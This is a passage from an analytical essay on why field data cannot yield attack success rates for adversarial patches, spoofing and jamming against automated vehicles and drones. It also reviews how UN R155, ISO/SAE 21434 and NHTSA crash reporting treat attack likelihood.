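Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish between systems that combine several cameras and systems that combine different types of sensor. Several cameras give less protection against a patch, because they all record the same printed pattern. A LiDAR may still detect a car that the pattern hides from the cameras, but it cannot help much with reading a speed limit, because the number is painted on a flat surface. A map can supply the limit, but may lack a temporary one at roadworks.

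A driver may stop at a sign that the car has missed. If drivers corrected nine out of ten such errors, a car that missed 10% of stop signs would drive through only 1% of them. *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk* similarly argues that human intervention would probably contain an attack on a Level 3 vehicle, while Level 4 and 5 vehicles have to handle an attack without human help.

I find this doubtful for Level 3. NHTSA's definition requires the human to be ready to take over when the system issues a request. An undetected sign would not trigger a request, so a successful hiding attack may produce no warning. The argument is stronger for Level 2, where the driver has to watch the road constantly, but it still depends on the driver doing so.

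Attackers can choose their target and change their method after a failure, so their success rate could be much higher than the average over a fixed set of test patterns. Sharifi and colleagues report a similar problem with radio jamming, where jammers that sense and react to a drone's signals can get around fixed defences. But copycats who print a pattern badly lower the success rate.

Drone owners' settings add further variation. Sharifi and colleagues explain that a drone that loses its control link may hover, fly home or land, depending on how its autopilot is configured. The same attack could therefore succeed at different rates against two drones of the same model.

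### Why field reports cannot supply the rate

Using reports from real roads avoids the problem of choosing representative test cars, but calculating an attack success rate requires a count of attempts. Crash reports omit failed attacks and successful ones that caused no crash.

NHTSA's reporting order, for example, requires a company to report a crash if an automated driving system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets certain criteria. For Level 2 systems, the crash must involve a death, a person taken to hospital, an inflated airbag or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For higher levels, the criteria also include towed vehicles and lesser property damage.

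A crash in this sense requires a physical impact. A car that runs a patched STOP sign on an empty road has not crashed, although the attack would count as a success in a test. Sudden braking for a false sign could appear in the data if another car rear-ends the braking car, because the definition covers crashes to which the automated vehicle contributed.

Even then, someone would have to recognise the attack. The public files include the vehicle's model, the road surface and what the vehicle hit, among other details. NHTSA's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, lists no separate item for suspected interference, so any description of an attack would probably appear in the written account of the crash. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of that account confidential.

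The data also do not show how much the vehicles drove, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA warns that the reports are not statistically representative of all crashes. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports.

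In a presentation for NHTSA, Espeland (2026) analysed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which a Level 4 or 5 system had been active, and said that the statistics were not safety claims. Suppose analysts could always recognise an attack and found none in these crashes. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of such crashes involving an attack would be 3/1,493, or about 0.2%. That result would be consistent with there having been no attackers, but also with thousands of attacks having failed.

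With mileage data, NHTSA could calculate crashes per million miles, which would help assess the overall safety of automated driving. To calculate an attack success rate, it would need to know how many encounters involved an attack, which can't be determined from mileage.

Other kinds of field evidence lack the same count:

- A recall covers vehicles with a suspected defect, whether or not anyone has exploited it. It may show how many vehicles share a weakness.
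- Statistics on interference with satellite positioning typically count receivers that lost their signal or reported implausible positions. One transmitter can affect many aircraft that nobody aimed at, and a receiver that resists may leave no trace in the figures.
- Wartime drone losses combine jamming with gunfire, bad weather and pilot error. A count of lost drones also leaves out those that flew on despite an attempt to jam them.

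Vehicle logs could give a closer measure of how often attacks succeed against vehicles in use. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to include vehicles already on the road in their monitoring, and to log data that help them detect attacks and analyse both attempted and successful ones. But logs record some outcomes more reliably than others. A receiver can log a counterfeit position that it rejects, but if it accepts the position, the log entry looks ordinary.

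Suppose attackers send false positions to 100 vehicles and succeed with 40. If 54 of the 60 failed attempts but only 8 of the 40 successful ones are identifiable as attacks in the logs, the recorded success rate is 8 of 62, or 13%, instead of 40%. When an attacker puts a patch on a sign, even failed attempts may be missing from the logs, because the car detects the sign as usual.

Regulators could at least improve the count of drone flights. In their survey, Sharifi and colleagues describe Remote ID, a US requirement that drones regularly broadcast their identity, position, speed and altitude. Collected broadcasts could show which models fly where and how often, and those counts could be used to weight each model's results in a rate for the whole fleet. Sharifi and colleagues also call Remote ID highly insecure, so the counts could include false entries.

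### How standards treat attack likelihood

Vehicle cybersecurity rules take into account how likely attacks are, but mostly through expert ratings. ISO/SAE 21434, the main engineering standard, rates attacks by feasibility. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes four levels, from high for attacks that take little effort to very low for those that take very great effort.

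One permitted method estimates this effort from five factors: the time needed, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the target, the window of opportunity and the equipment. Analysts then combine feasibility with the severity of the damage to rate the risk. An attack that always works but needs expensive equipment could score as less feasible than a patch that anyone can print but that works on few cars.

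A measured success rate could still help analysts estimate the time factor. If each attempt independently succeeds 20% of the time, an attacker needs five attempts on average. But if the attack always works on one car in five and never on the others, repeating it on a resistant car is useless, and an attacker who knows which model is vulnerable needs only one attempt. Analysts would therefore need results for each model as well as the fleet average.

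UN Regulation No. 155 defines risk as the "potential" that a threat will exploit a vulnerability and cause harm, which does not require a numerical probability. Approval authorities check the manufacturer's documents, including its risk assessment and test results. They also test a vehicle of the type being approved to verify that the documented security measures are in place. In the regulation, "sampling" means choosing which measures to test, with a focus on high risks, rather than drawing a random sample of cars.

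The regulation requires manufacturers to have done "appropriate and sufficient testing" of whether their measures work, but its provisions on approval set neither a number of runs nor a maximum attack success rate. How well these rules fit adversarial patches is also debatable, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a patch on a sign doesn't touch those components.

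The British agency describes the regulation as audit-based, with authorities assessing a manufacturer's management system and interviewing its staff. This has advantages over a fixed test, since a manufacturer could tune its detector to pass a test with six known patterns and remain vulnerable to a seventh. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), participants in an international workshop concluded that the regulation worked mainly through the risk analysis it requires and that its annex of threats should not become a checklist.

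The safety standards ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 connect model errors to system failures, so they come closer to addressing what an attack does to the whole vehicle. A system-level success rate could serve as evidence of that connection, but Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, in describing the standards, mention no required rate and no method for estimating how often attackers will try.

A required rate for drones would first need an agreed test. Sharifi and colleagues find no standard benchmark for resistance to jamming, and the studies they reviewed use different jammers, radio conditions and measures. They call for shared test facilities and metrics.

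Authorities could use measured attack success rates under UN Regulation No. 155, which already requires them to tell one another which "minimum performance levels" they have adopted for its requirements. An authority could set such a level for sign recognition, for example no successful attack in 59 independent runs with patterns the manufacturer has not seen. It could also require a new test whenever an update changes the detector, and publish which vehicle models use the tested version.
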